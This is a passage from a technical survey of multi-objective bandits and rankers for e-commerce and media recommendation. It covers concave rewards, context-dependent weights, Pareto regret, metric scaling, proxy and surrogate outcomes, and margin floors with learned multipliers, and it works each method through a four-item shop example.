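Mehrotra and Carterette report their results without figures. Optimising clicks, listening time and two other measures together improved each measure more than optimising it alone did. This would be impossible with unlimited data, so the gain must come from faster or more stable learning. Similarly, Mercari's graded reward raised taps more than training on taps had. Mehrotra and Carterette also found that adding a business objective, such as exposure by gender, brought significant gains without a loss in user measures.

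### Concave rewards

*Contextual Bandits with Concave Rewards, and an Application to Fair Ranking* (Do, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider class of objectives. The team can supply any concave function $f$ of the average rewards, such as a weighted sum or the Gini index. Concave roughly means that further gains in an objective never count for more than earlier ones.

After each round, the algorithm updates $\hat s_t$, the average of all the reward vectors so far. It then gives an ordinary bandit, such as LinUCB, the single reward

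$$\tilde r_t=\nabla f(\hat s_{t-1})\cdot r_t$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ contains the slope of $f$ in each objective. The bandit therefore still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the results so far.

For example, let $f=2\ln(\text{clicks})+\ln(\text{margin})$, so that 1% more clicks is worth as much as 2% more margin. The slopes are $2/\text{clicks}$ and $1/\text{margin}$, which gives an effective weight of

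$$w=\frac{\text{clicks}}{2\times\text{margin}}$$

If the shop has shown only D so far, $w$ is $0.18/0.036=5$, and the bandit switches to A. As average margin recovers, $w$ falls below 0.667 and the bandit switches to B. $w$ then settles near 0.588, where B and D tie, and the bandit alternates between them. In the long run, B gets 88% of the exposure and D gets 12%, for 1,271 clicks and 1,080 of margin per 10,000 impressions. The bandit can therefore reach a mixture that it could not reach with a fixed weight.

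Do and colleagues measure regret as $f^*-f(\hat s_T)$, where $f^*$ is the best value any policy could achieve on expected rewards. They prove that this regret is at most the ordinary regret of the underlying bandit divided by $T$, plus terms that shrink to zero. With LinUCB and linear rewards, the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires $f$ to be known and its slope to be bounded. The logarithm's slope grows without bound as average margin approaches zero, and the logarithm is undefined if average margin is negative. The Gini index has kinks where two objectives swap rank, so Do and colleagues smooth it first.

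In simulations with 50 arms and 5 or 20 objectives, one version of the method performed about as well as the Spotify bandit, which has no such guarantee. Both converged after about 100 rounds.

They also built a version for rankings, which treats the exposure of every item as an objective alongside user satisfaction. It sorts items by their predicted value to the user plus a bonus that is larger for items with little exposure so far. They tested it in simulations based on the 50 most active listeners and 50 most played items in a Last.fm data set, where it balanced satisfaction and equal exposure better than the other methods compared. One of those methods, which had no guarantee, did about as well for the first 10,000 rounds and then got worse, so a short trial would not have shown the difference. None of these experiments included prices or margin, or ran on live traffic.

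### Weights that depend on context

Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro (2026), in *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media*, let the weights vary with the situation. Their system suggests films to the people who plan the schedule of Radio Télévision Suisse, a Swiss public broadcaster. Each film gets five scores between 0 and 1, for expected audience, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels, and how soon the broadcasting rights expire. For a slot with features $x$, the weights are

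$$w(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ux+b)$$

The softmax function makes the weights positive and add up to 1. The system draws plausible values for $U$ and $b$, calculates the weights, and suggests the films with the highest weighted sums. A planner accepts or rejects each film, and the system learns by adjusting $U$ and $b$ to predict that response better. Planners can also state which objectives mattered.

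The evaluation used past schedules, with 75 decisions for testing:

| Method | Top ten includes a film that suits the slot | Top ten includes the film actually chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that depend on context | 98.7% | 18.7% |
| LinUCB | 94.7% | 18.7% |
| Fixed weights set by planners | 92.0% | 20.0% |
| Expected audience only | 81.3% | 2.7% |
| Learned weights, the same for every slot | 80.0% | 1.3% |

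The lead over fixed weights in the first column is five decisions out of 75. Planners' own rules define which films suit a slot. The method has no regret guarantee. It also converts the weighted sum into an acceptance probability that can only fall between 50% and 73%, so it can't represent a film that planners would almost certainly reject.

Varying the weights makes sense if the objectives matter more in some situations than in others, as when someone wants a family film on Saturday and a classic on Wednesday. A shop that cares only about total clicks and total margin should use the same weight for every query. Suppose it sells items A to D under two queries and uses a weight of 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so it shows D for the first and A for the second. Moving 1,000 impressions of the first query to B loses 60 clicks and gains 102 in margin. Moving 3,000 impressions of the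 second query to B gains 60 clicks and loses 90 in margin. Together, the changes leave total clicks unchanged and add 12 to margin, so the original policy was not Pareto-optimal.

### Whether several objectives are harder to learn

Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, answer no, for a particular definition of regret. Let $\mu_a$ be the vector of expected rewards for arm $a$. One arm dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto gap of an arm is the smallest equal addition to all its rewards after which no arm dominates it:

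$$\Delta_a^{P}=\inf\{\varepsilon\ge 0:\ \mu_a+\varepsilon\mathbf 1\ \text{is not dominated by any}\ \mu_b\},\qquad R_T^{P}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{A_t}^{P}$$

Pareto regret, $R_T^P$, adds up the gaps of the arms $A_t$ that the bandit chose. For example, item E from earlier has a click rate of 0.05 and no margin. Its gap is 0.07, because B dominates it until E's click rate reaches 0.12.

Guan and Xu define $g^\dagger$ as the largest gap, across objectives, between the best and second-best arms. With $K$ arms, their algorithm has an expected Pareto regret of order $K\log T/g^\dagger$, and they show that no consistently good algorithm can improve on this order in general. The rate is the same as for a bandit that learns only the easiest objective, and the number of objectives does not affect the main term. The result assumes rewards between 0 and 1, no context, a positive $g^\dagger$, and feedback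 on every objective at once. The last assumption fails for returns and repeat purchases, which are observed later.

The algorithm compares the two most promising arms on each objective. When the leader on any objective is clearly ahead, the algorithm commits to that arm permanently. No other arm can dominate the unique best arm on an objective, because every other arm is worse on that objective.

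Low Pareto regret does not protect margin in the four-item shop. No item dominates another, so every item has a Pareto gap of zero, and a bandit that shows only D has no Pareto regret, however much margin it loses. The algorithm would probably choose D too. Once the shop divides margin by 15 to fit the range from 0 to 1, the best item for clicks leads by 0.03, while the best item for margin leads by only 0.002, so the algorithm would probably identify the best item for clicks first.

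Guan and Xu tested the algorithm on subsets of ten arms from data on Spotify tracks and short videos. It had the lowest Pareto regret in all six groups of tests. They also measured how far each method fell short on its worst objective, and by that measure a bandit with weighted sums did better in three of the six groups. They suggest that the extra difficulty may lie in this kind of fairness.

### Units and scale

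Clicks and margin have different units, so a team has to put them on a common scale before "equal weight" means anything. Amazon sets its weights from the past mean and variance of each objective, so that each contributes comparably to the total. In the four-item shop under equal exposure, three reasonable ways of equalising the scales give three different answers:

| Divide each objective by | Implied $w$ | Item shown |
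|---|---|---|
| Its standard deviation across impressions | 0.355 | D |
| Its standard deviation across the items' averages | 0.590 | B |
| Its mean | 1.58 | A |

The Gini index is also sensitive to units, because it compares objectives by size. With weights of 1 and 1/2 and unscaled rewards, the index selects B if the shop measures margin in euros, A if in cents, and D if in thousands of euros. The logarithmic reward avoids this problem, because changing the units only adds a constant.

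Maëtz and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their system. They designed and scaled the five scores by hand, and the scales affect the weights the system learns. They plan to add checks that no score dominates just because it varies more.

Updating the scale automatically can make the bandit alternate between D and A. Suppose that every month the shop recalculates the standard deviations across impressions from the bandit's own traffic. After a month of showing only D, margin varies very little, so the implied $w$ rises to about 2 and the bandit switches to A. After a month of A, margin varies a great deal, so $w$ falls to about 0.2 and the bandit goes back to D. Taking the scale from a fixed period or from the hold-out prevents this cycle.

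### Who sets the weights

At Dream11, business strategy determines the weights. At the Swiss broadcaster, planners discussed and agreed on fixed weights, which did much better than a bandit that tried to learn one set for every slot. People who know the business can therefore provide good starting weights.

Managers may find a trade-off easier to judge as an amount of money per click than as a weight. Showing D instead of B costs 1.70 of margin for each extra click. Margin already includes what clicks earn through orders, so the choice is right only if a click is worth at least 1.70 for other reasons, such as bringing the shopper back. A weight of 0.5 on margin implies that it is, but few managers would agree.

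Giving a click an explicit value also makes disagreements easier to see. If one department values a click at 0.50 and another at 2, they want different items in the slot, and someone responsible for both departments has to decide.

### When the meaning of a weight changes

A weight can become wrong without being changed. Suppose the shop uses $w=0.65$, which selects B. A redesign with larger photographs raises every click rate by 20% but leaves orders and margin per impression unchanged. D's lead in clicks over B grows from 0.060 to 0.072, which raises the weight at which the two tie to 0.706. Because the shop's weight is now below that point, the bandit switches to D, and margin falls from 1,200 to 180 per 10,000 impressions. The extra clicks brought no extra orders, but the reward still values each click the same.

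Price rises have the opposite effect because they raise cash margins, which gives margin more influence. A team can guard against both effects by recalculating the switching points after any large change and checking whether the current weight has crossed one.

The weights also apply to predictions, and those predictions can fail when a large weight moves the policy far from past data, as happened with basket value at Uber Eats.

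### Objectives still outside the sum

Adding margin to the reward does not protect returns, repeat custom or anything else that is still missing. If $h$ is an outcome outside the sum, the covariance rule gives its rate of change under the exponential tilt as

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,h)+w\,\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(m,h)$$

The new term can also be negative. In the earlier example of the two dresses, the red one scores higher on both clicks and margin at the time of the order. The bandit therefore selects it under any positive weight, and would also do so under the Gini index or any other function that rises with both, even though the blue dress earns more after returns. The shop can fix this only by changing what it measures, for instance by using an estimate of margin after returns instead.

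## Fitting the proxy to the outcome that matters

Returns and repeat purchases are known too late for a bandit that updates every day, so it needs a faster reward. A team can look for a proxy that has correlated with the slow outcome. Which proxy looks best can depend on whether the team measures that correlation across users or across experiments.

### Users and experiments can give opposite answers

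Suppose half of a shop's visitors are keen shoppers and half are casual ones.

| Visitors | Clicks per month | Margin per month |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 2 | 2 |
| Keen | 10 | 10 |

Across users, clicks and margin have a correlation of 1, and each extra click goes with one extra unit of margin. The shop has also run three A/B tests of its ranking, with these average changes per visitor:

| Change tested | Clicks | Margin |
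|---|---|---|
| Cheaper items higher up | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Larger discount badges | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Fewer clearance items | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Across the tests, the correlation is −1, and margin falls by 0.5 for each extra click. Both tables are correct. Keen shoppers click and spend a lot, but getting a casual shopper to click more doesn't make her keen. A bandit changes the ranking, not the visitors, so the tests are the better guide to its effect.

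Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe such cases with a linear model that includes an unmeasured trait $U$. Here $U$ is 1 for keen shoppers and 0 for casual ones, and

$$\text{clicks}=2+8U+\pi A,\qquad \text{margin}=3-0.5\times\text{clicks}+12U$$

where $A$ is 1 for visitors who get the change and $\pi$ is its effect on clicks. Random assignment gives both groups the same average $U$, apart from chance, so the term $12U$ cancels out of the comparison and leaves the −0.5.

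Small tests can mislead because one group usually has a few more keen shoppers by chance, which raises both its clicks and its margin. Suppose the shop's usual tests have 2,000 visitors per group and move clicks by about 0.1 per visitor in either direction. The measured effects on clicks and margin would then have a correlation of about +0.5, although the true correlation is −1. Bibaut and colleagues show that adding more tests of the same size does not remove this bias. With 200,000 visitors per group, the measured correlation would be about −0.93.

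In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) checks for the problem by splitting each experiment's users into two halves. A team can then compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on margin in the other, so a chance surplus of keen shoppers in one half does not distort both measurements.

### Sensitivity against agreement

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test, $\hat\Delta_P$, and the true effect on the long-term outcome, $\Delta_N$:

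$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_N,\hat\Delta_P)=\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_N,\Delta_P)}{\sqrt{1+\xi/\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_P)}}$$

The numerator measures how well the true effects agree. In the denominator, $\xi$ is the variance due to noise within the test, and $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_P)$ measures how much the proxy truly moves from one experiment to the next. Noise shrinks as tests grow, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. For example, if the noise is 0.2 times the true variance for clicks and 8 times for orders in a test with 100,000 visitors, the result is:

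| Proxy | True correlation with long-term margin | Quality at 100,000 visitors | Quality at 1 million visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Orders | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

A bandit that learns for months gathers a lot of data, as a large test does. A team choosing its reward should therefore probably give more weight to how well the reward agrees with the outcome that matters than an analyst choosing a metric for a one-week test would.

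Tripuraneni and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of three proxies to 307 A/B tests of a recommender system. On tests left out of the fitting, the mixture had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. Under their normal model, a proxy with a quality of 0.30 moves in the same direction as the long-term outcome only about 60% of the time, though many of the disagreements would involve effects close to zero.

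In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) compared 70 metrics across over 300 experiments at Google. They also found that the metrics that changed significantly most often tended to agree least with the later change in daily active users. The mixture of metrics they chose as a proxy reached significance 8.5 times as often as daily active users measured early in the test. In over 500 later experiments, the proxy and the long-term outcome never moved significantly in opposite directions, though in other analyses they did so in under 1% of experiments. The researchers still recommend a long-term hold-out that covers every launch based on the proxy, and they refit the mixture every five or six months.

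When the final outcome is measurable but noisy, a team can combine it with the proxy. At Netflix, Chou studied 50 variants from 15 tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, and the effects on the two were strongly correlated, unlike the effects on taps and purchases at Mercari. The best decision rule put 52% of the weight on clicks and the rest on plays when each group had 5 million users, but only about 10% on clicks when each had 25 million.

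In Chou's simulations, a rule based only on the proxy approved more useless changes as the tests grew. A large test can detect that a change raises clicks slightly, but more data on clicks can't show that plays have stayed the same.

### The surrogate assumption

Another approach predicts the slow outcome from several fast ones. The team takes historical records, fits a model of, say, 90-day margin given first-week behaviour, and applies the model to both groups in a new test. The difference between the average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. Researchers call the prediction a surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions under which it is correct. Users must be randomly assigned in the new test, and

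$$A\perp Y\mid S,X\qquad\text{and}\qquad G\perp Y\mid S,X$$

Here $A$ is the user's group, $Y$ the slow outcome, $S$ the fast measures, $X$ what the shop knew about the user beforehand, and $G$ whether the record comes from the new test or the historical data. The first condition, surrogacy, means that once we know $S$ and $X$, the user's group gives no further information about $Y$. The second, comparability, means that the relationship between the fast measures and the slow outcome is the same in the new test as in the historical data.

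According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), surrogacy combines two restrictions. The first is that no unmeasured trait may affect both the fast and the slow outcomes, the way keenness does in the example above. The second is that the change must affect the slow outcome only through the fast ones. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) illustrates the second restriction with price discounts, whose effect on later revenue would have to pass through something the company observes early, such as content consumption.

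A new policy can break the second restriction. Suppose a shop's past tests changed photographs and page layout, and their results imply that an extra order in the first week is worth 12 of margin over 90 days. A new bandit learns to promote cheap items that take three weeks to arrive. It raises first-week orders by 0.02 per visitor, so the index predicts a gain of 0.24. But the slow deliveries drive away repeat custom worth 0.40 per visitor:

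$$\Delta Y=\beta\,\Delta S+d=12\times0.02-0.40=-0.16$$

The direct effect $d$ bypasses first-week orders, so the index would predict a gain of 0.24 regardless of $d$. Bibaut and colleagues show that past tests can still reveal $\beta$ if their direct effects were unrelated to their effects on the proxy, but $\beta$ then predicts only the part of a new effect that passes through the proxy. Adding delivery time to $S$ would help only if delivery times had varied in the historical data. Similarly, the random rankings at Uber Eats had almost never included a page of only expensive restaurants.

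*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) relaxes both conditions by fitting the relationship to the average results of whole experiments instead of individual users' results. This requires at least as many past experiments as short-term measurements, and usually far more, so a team using seven daily figures would need at least seven experiments.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But the experts said reversals are more common with signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation of games, and pricing. Facebook, for example, removed most quality terms from the ranking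 for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active.

Much of this evidence compares a metric with its own later value. It gives some support for using two-week margin as a proxy for six-month margin. The experts would call this proxy an autosurrogate and consider it hard to beat. The evidence doesn't show how often clicks and margin move in opposite directions.

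### Alibaba's learned score

In *DCEO*, Alibaba's search team (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learned a proxy from ordinary logs instead of past experiments. The proxy is an item score meant to raise each user's GMV over four days. The existing ranker added up the logarithms of several predictions, using fixed weights that engineers tuned through repeated A/B tests. DCEO adds the term $\lambda\log p$ to this sum, where $p$ is the learned score.

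$p$ is built from 17 predictions made by existing models, including the chances of a click, a basket addition and a purchase, the expected order value, and the chance that a click leads to a purchase worth more than 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000. For each search, a neural network called the actor takes in features of the user and the request and produces 17 weights that add up to 1. The score is the weighted average of the predictions. If the actor put a weight of 0.4 on the click prediction and 0.6 on the prediction for a purchase above 1,000, an item with predictions of 0.20 and 0.05 would score 0.11, and one with 0.10 and 0.20 would score 0.16.

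Four-day GMV belongs to a user, not to an item, so training averages $p$ over everything a user saw in one day. Call this average $P$. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the user's four-day GMV from $P$ and from features $z$ such as the user's purchase history. The actor's weights then move in the direction that increases the critic's estimate of what a 5% rise in $P$ would do:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(z,1.05P)-h(z,P)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(z,P)]}$$

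where $h$ is the critic's prediction and RCE stands for relative causal effect. Only the actor runs in the live system.

Zhang and colleagues adjust $P$ to a fixed count of 100 impressions, because the ranking also affects how much people browse. If a user sees 100 items and dislikes 2% of them, she dislikes 2 items. If a better ranking cuts that rate to 1.5% and she stays to see 150 items, the count rises to 2.25. Rates can also mislead. If she clicks on 10% of the first 100 items and 6% of the next 100, her click rate falls from 10% to 8% just because she kept browsing. To correct for this, they multiply the average over 200 impressions by the ratio of the 100-impression average to the 200-impression average, which another model predicts. In this example the ratio is 0.10/0.08.

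On stored data, the final version had an RCE of 0.053, meaning that a 5% rise in $P$ would raise four-day GMV by an estimated 5.3%. An actor trained just to make predicted GMV high had an RCE of 0.022. The final version put an average weight of 0.40 on clicks and 0.21 on purchases above 1,000.

In a 41-day live test, DCEO raised GMV by 0.36%, clicks by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12%, so the average purchase was worth about 0.24% more. The control ranking used a conventional estimate of GMV (the chance of a click times the chance of a purchase times the expected value), with the same strength in the formula. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Both rankings used a value-based proxy, so the test doesn't show how much either would gain over a click reward.

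It is doubtful whether the estimated effect is causal, because the critic's inputs describe the user but not what she searched for that day. Someone replacing a broken fridge gets high predictions for expensive purchases and spends a lot, regardless of the order in which the fridges appear. The critic may attribute her spending to $P$, which is the keen-shopper problem again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders could bias the estimate.

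Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training methods adds to the doubt. Used alone, the causal objective reached an RCE of 0.031, while a simpler objective reached 0.048. The simpler objective rewards the actor only when users with higher GMV also have higher $P$ after adjusting for their features, so most of the improvement could come from better-adjusted correlation. The live result is stronger evidence that the score is useful than any of these offline figures. They suggest varying $\lambda$ at random, which would provide experimental data for the critic.

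### Learning the weights from randomised weights

Two short-video platforms have randomised the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* treats each set of weights as one action in a bandit problem and a final metric, such as retention, as the reward. The first platform's ranker combined nine predictions, including those for likes and shares. For three weeks, the team gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and recorded what they did.

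The team then used off-policy evaluation to estimate the reward $\hat V$ of weights that nobody had deployed. The formula is the inverse propensity one given earlier, but it divides by the sum of the probability ratios instead of the number of users. Hardly anyone got exactly the weights under evaluation, so the method also counts users who got similar weights, and counts them less the further their weights are from the ones under evaluation.

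The team chose the weights that maximised the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, $\hat V-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, where SE is the standard error, because maximising $\hat V$ itself would risk Goodhart's law. They enlarged the usual standard error, which is too small when a few users dominate the estimate. The adjustment that did best in simulations doubles the variance if one user supplies half of the weighted reward and multiplies it by ten if one user supplies 90%.

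Retention was too noisy even with 4.5 million users, and its interval allowed for an increase of up to 300%. The team therefore used a more sensitive reward, itself learned from past A/B tests to agree with the final metric. The live tests lasted two weeks and gave these 95% intervals:

| Outcome | First platform, 6.4 million users | Second platform, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
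| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Retention the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |

The learned reward rose on both platforms. Retention also rose on the second, which learned separate weights for each feed, but showed no detectable change on the first.

Counting users with similar weights assumes that similar weights give similar results. This assumption fails in the one-slot shop near a weight of 0.588, where B replaces D. If the team evaluated a weight of 0.60 and counted users with nearby weights, using a standard deviation of 0.05, it would estimate a margin of about 810 per 10,000 impressions, although the true figure is 1,200. The method is better suited to rankings over thousands of queries, because their totals change more smoothly with the weight.

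YouTube has automated the search for reward functions. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe language-model agents that analyse user logs, write new reward functions and score them on fast proxies, such as how well the trained ranker predicts long watches. Because a better proxy score doesn't guarantee a better outcome, other agents choose which candidates to test live against slower business metrics. One new reward raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%, with an interval of 0.02% to 0.08%. The system runs on the order of a hundred experiments a week. If a hundred candidates all had no effect, about 2.5 would still show a significant gain at the 95% level, so retesting the winners later becomes more important as the number of tests grows.

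### When the final outcome is GMV

Maximising even a perfect proxy for GMV can lower margin. The second shop described earlier keeps 2, 5, 10 and 15 on each order of A, B, C and D respectively. A and B tie for the highest revenue, at 6,000 per 10,000 impressions, so a bandit that maximised revenue would show one of them. Its margin would be 200 with A or 600 with B, compared with 838 under equal exposure and 1,350 for the click bandit.

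DCEO can train on outcomes other than four-day GMV. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with four-day clicks, the actor put 99.9% of the weight on the click prediction. A shop could use margin as the outcome in the same way, but the actor can only reweight its 17 predictions, and none of them depends on what an item costs the shop. Two kettles with the same price and appeal would get the same score even if one earned the shop four times as much. The shop would also have to add a margin prediction to the inputs, and extend the four-day window if it wanted to count returns.

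## Setting minimum levels and priorities

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in clicks can make up for any loss of margin. A team that doesn't want this can maximise clicks while keeping average margin at or above a minimum level, called a floor.

### A margin floor in the four-item shop

Suppose the one-slot shop with items A to D wants as many clicks as possible while margin stays at its equal-exposure level of 0.087 per impression:

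$$\max_\pi\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a \pi(a)\,m(a)\ge 0.087$$

Both sums are linear in exposure, so the best policy needs at most two items. One has to earn more than 0.087 and the other less, which leaves four possible pairs. If B gets a share $p$ and D gets the rest, then

$$0.120\,p+0.018\,(1-p)=0.087,\qquad p=\frac{0.069}{0.102}\approx 0.68$$

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

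| Pair | Share of the first item | Clicks per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | 68% | 1,394 |
| A and D | 52% | 1,382 |
| B and C | 45% | 1,365 |
| A and C | 30% | 1,350 |

The best policy therefore shows B about 68% of the time and D about 32%. Clicks rise by 1.4% over equal exposure. They rise by 31% when the bandit ignores margin, but nearly all of that gain comes from giving up margin.

### The multiplier as a price

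The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the floor to the objective with a multiplier $\nu\ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\nu)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)+\nu\Bigl(\sum_a \pi(a)\,m(a)-0.087\Bigr)$$

For a fixed $\nu$, this is a weighted sum with $\nu$ as the weight on margin. The team chooses the floor, and the algorithm finds the weight. B and D must score equally at the best policy, because otherwise moving exposure to the higher-scoring one would raise $L$. They score equally at the weight found earlier, so $\nu\approx0.588$.

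The multiplier is the price of the floor in clicks. Raising the floor by 10 units of margin per 10,000 impressions costs about 5.9 clicks. The price changes with the floor:

| Margin floor per 10,000 | Best policy | Clicks | Price of one more unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | D | 1,800 | 0 |
| 435 | 25% B, 75% D | 1,650 | 0.588 clicks |
| 870 | 68% B, 32% D | 1,394 | 0.588 clicks |
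| 1,350 | 50% A, 50% B | 1,100 | 0.667 clicks |
| Above 1,500 | None | – | – |

The shadow price in the first row is zero because D already earns more than the floor. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) relies on this property, called complementary slackness, in its proofs.

### Learning the price online

A bandit doesn't know the right price in advance, so it adjusts $\nu$ after each period:

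$$\nu_{t+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \nu_t+\eta\,(0.087-m_t)\bigr)$$

Here $m_t$ is the average margin in the latest period and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the shop updates every hour with $\eta=1$, starts at $\nu=0$, and already knows the items' click rates and margins. It shows D first. D's margin is 0.069 below the floor, so $\nu$ rises by that amount each hour. After nine hours, $\nu$ passes 0.588 and the bandit switches to B. B's margin is 0.033 above the floor, so $\nu$ falls again. It takes about two hours of B to offset each hour of D, which produces the 68:32 split.

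Until $\nu$ first reaches 0.588, the shop earns only D's margin. A team can avoid this by starting $\nu$ too high, but the bandit then begins with A and gives up some clicks.

The multiplier $\nu$ also limits the accumulated shortfall, which can't exceed $(\nu_{T+1}-\nu_1)/\eta$ after $T$ periods. The average shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero if $\nu$ levels off. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) uses the same kind of update and bounds overspending in a similar way.

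In a knapsack bandit, each choice earns a reward and uses limited resources, such as an advertising budget. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) gives an algorithm that learns a weight for each resource and updates it by multiplication rather than addition. Another of its algorithms achieves strong regret guarantees without calculating these weights. A margin floor fits the version in which resources can be replenished, because an impression of D uses 0.069 of the allowance and an impression of B restores 0.033.

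*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (2022) allows both maximum and minimum levels and treats learning as a repeated game. One algorithm picks items to raise the combined score, and a second picks which constraint to emphasise to lower it. The guarantee holds for any two algorithms that each have low enough regret. The second algorithm's task is easier because each impression gives a result for every constraint, while the first gets a result only for the item it displayed. Feedback on product returns, however, would arrive weeks late.

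### Amazon's constrained ranker

Momma, Bagheri Garakani and Sun (2019), in *Multi-objective Relevance Ranking*, built constraints into LambdaMART, a supervised ranker that adds small decision trees one at a time. Each tree reduces a pairwise loss like the one Mercari used for its graded reward. Here the main loss concerned purchases, and every other objective $k$ had its own loss $C_k$ with an upper limit $b_k$. After each tree, the multipliers change as follows:

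$$\alpha_k\leftarrow\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } C_k<b_k\\ \alpha_k+\mu\,(C_k-b_k) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The next tree reduces the purchase loss plus each of the other losses times its multiplier $\alpha_k$. In preliminary tests, resetting a multiplier to zero as soon as its limit was met worked better than letting it decline gradually.

The other objectives were product labels, such as whether a product offered an extra benefit to certain customers. To choose the limits, the team trained small models and found that NDCG rose almost in proportion to the cut in loss. With the largest $\mu$, the ranker could cut the losses for two of these objectives by 30%. When the limits required 50% cuts, it narrowly missed both, and purchase NDCG fell by 1.6% on the training data.

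The full-size test used about a million search records and four extra objectives. The aim was to place at least 1% more products with each label in the top 5 and top 22 results. A search over weights produced 144 models, 7 of which met the aim. The constrained method needed two models, one of them to measure the starting losses. Its gains ranged from 1.8% to 4.3%, and purchase NDCG fell 0.07%. After Momma and colleagues relaxed the limits by about a fifth, purchase NDCG was down 0.03%, the same as in the best of the seven weighted models. The constraints therefore greatly reduced the searching needed but did not clearly improve the trade-off. The evaluation was offline and did not include margin as an objective.

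### Putting objectives in order

A team may find it easier to rank its objectives than to choose a minimum level. A lexicographic order compares items on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. For the two equally relevant kettles described earlier, putting relevance first and margin second raises margin without lowering NDCG.

Click rates seldom tie exactly. In the four-item shop, putting clicks first always selects D and putting margin first always selects A. The team could treat items as tied if their click rates are within 0.03 of the best, which would select C, with 1,500 clicks and 600 of margin. But that tolerance sets a minimum click rate, which the team still has to choose.

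*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit for objectives ranked by priority. It predicts every objective for every remaining item and shows the item with the most uncertain prediction. It then goes through the objectives in order of priority, removing items that are clearly worse than the current leader. As its predictions improve, it allows a smaller gap between an item and the leader.

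With high probability, the regret on objective $i$ grows no faster than

$$W_i\,\sqrt{J}\,(d_1+d_2)\,k\,\sqrt{T},\qquad W_i=1+w+\dots+w^{\,i-1}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. $J$ is the number of objectives, $d_1$ and $d_2$ count the features on each side of a pairing such as user and item, and $k$ limits how complex their interactions can be. The constant $w$ is an exchange rate: no item may beat the best item on a lower objective by more than $w$ times what it loses on a higher one.

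If the four-item shop puts clicks first, $w$ has to be at least 1.7, because B earns 1.70 more margin than D for each click it loses. For the two jackets with click rates of 0.100 and 0.101, $w$ has to be 100, which makes the bound for margin 101 times as loose as the bound for clicks. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-ties, where margin should matter most.

The bound also measures regret on every objective against the item that ranks first under the priority order. When clicks have the highest priority, that item is D. A bandit that shows only D has no regret on margin by this definition, even though margin is 79% lower than under equal exposure.

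When a bandit learned only the first of three objectives in simulations of 10,000 rounds, its regret on the other two grew almost linearly. The new method did much better on those two. A version with fixed weights that favoured the higher priorities did best on them but took 228 seconds per run, compared with 4. Xue and colleagues did not test either method on real shoppers.

### Influence shares at Shopee

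Shopee, an online marketplace, constrains how much each factor affects the ranking. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Steer*, describe its system, Sortify, which tunes a formula that adds up contributions from factors such as orders, GMV and advertising. For two items $i$ and $j$, let $\Delta_f$ be the difference in their scores due to factor $f$. That factor's influence on the pair is

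$$s_f(i,j)=\frac{|\Delta_f|}{\sum_g|\Delta_g|}$$

For example, if the first of two kettles leads by 0.4 on orders, the second leads by 0.3 on GMV and the first leads by 0.1 on advertising, the shares are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Sortify averages these shares over many pairs and gives more weight to pairs near the top of the page. The shares always add up to 100%, so GMV's share can rise only if another share falls.

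In each round, Sortify tries 5,000 settings of seven parameters on stored data and picks the one that maximises

$$10\times(\text{relative rise in GMV's share})-\sum_j \kappa_j\,\max(0,v_j)^2$$

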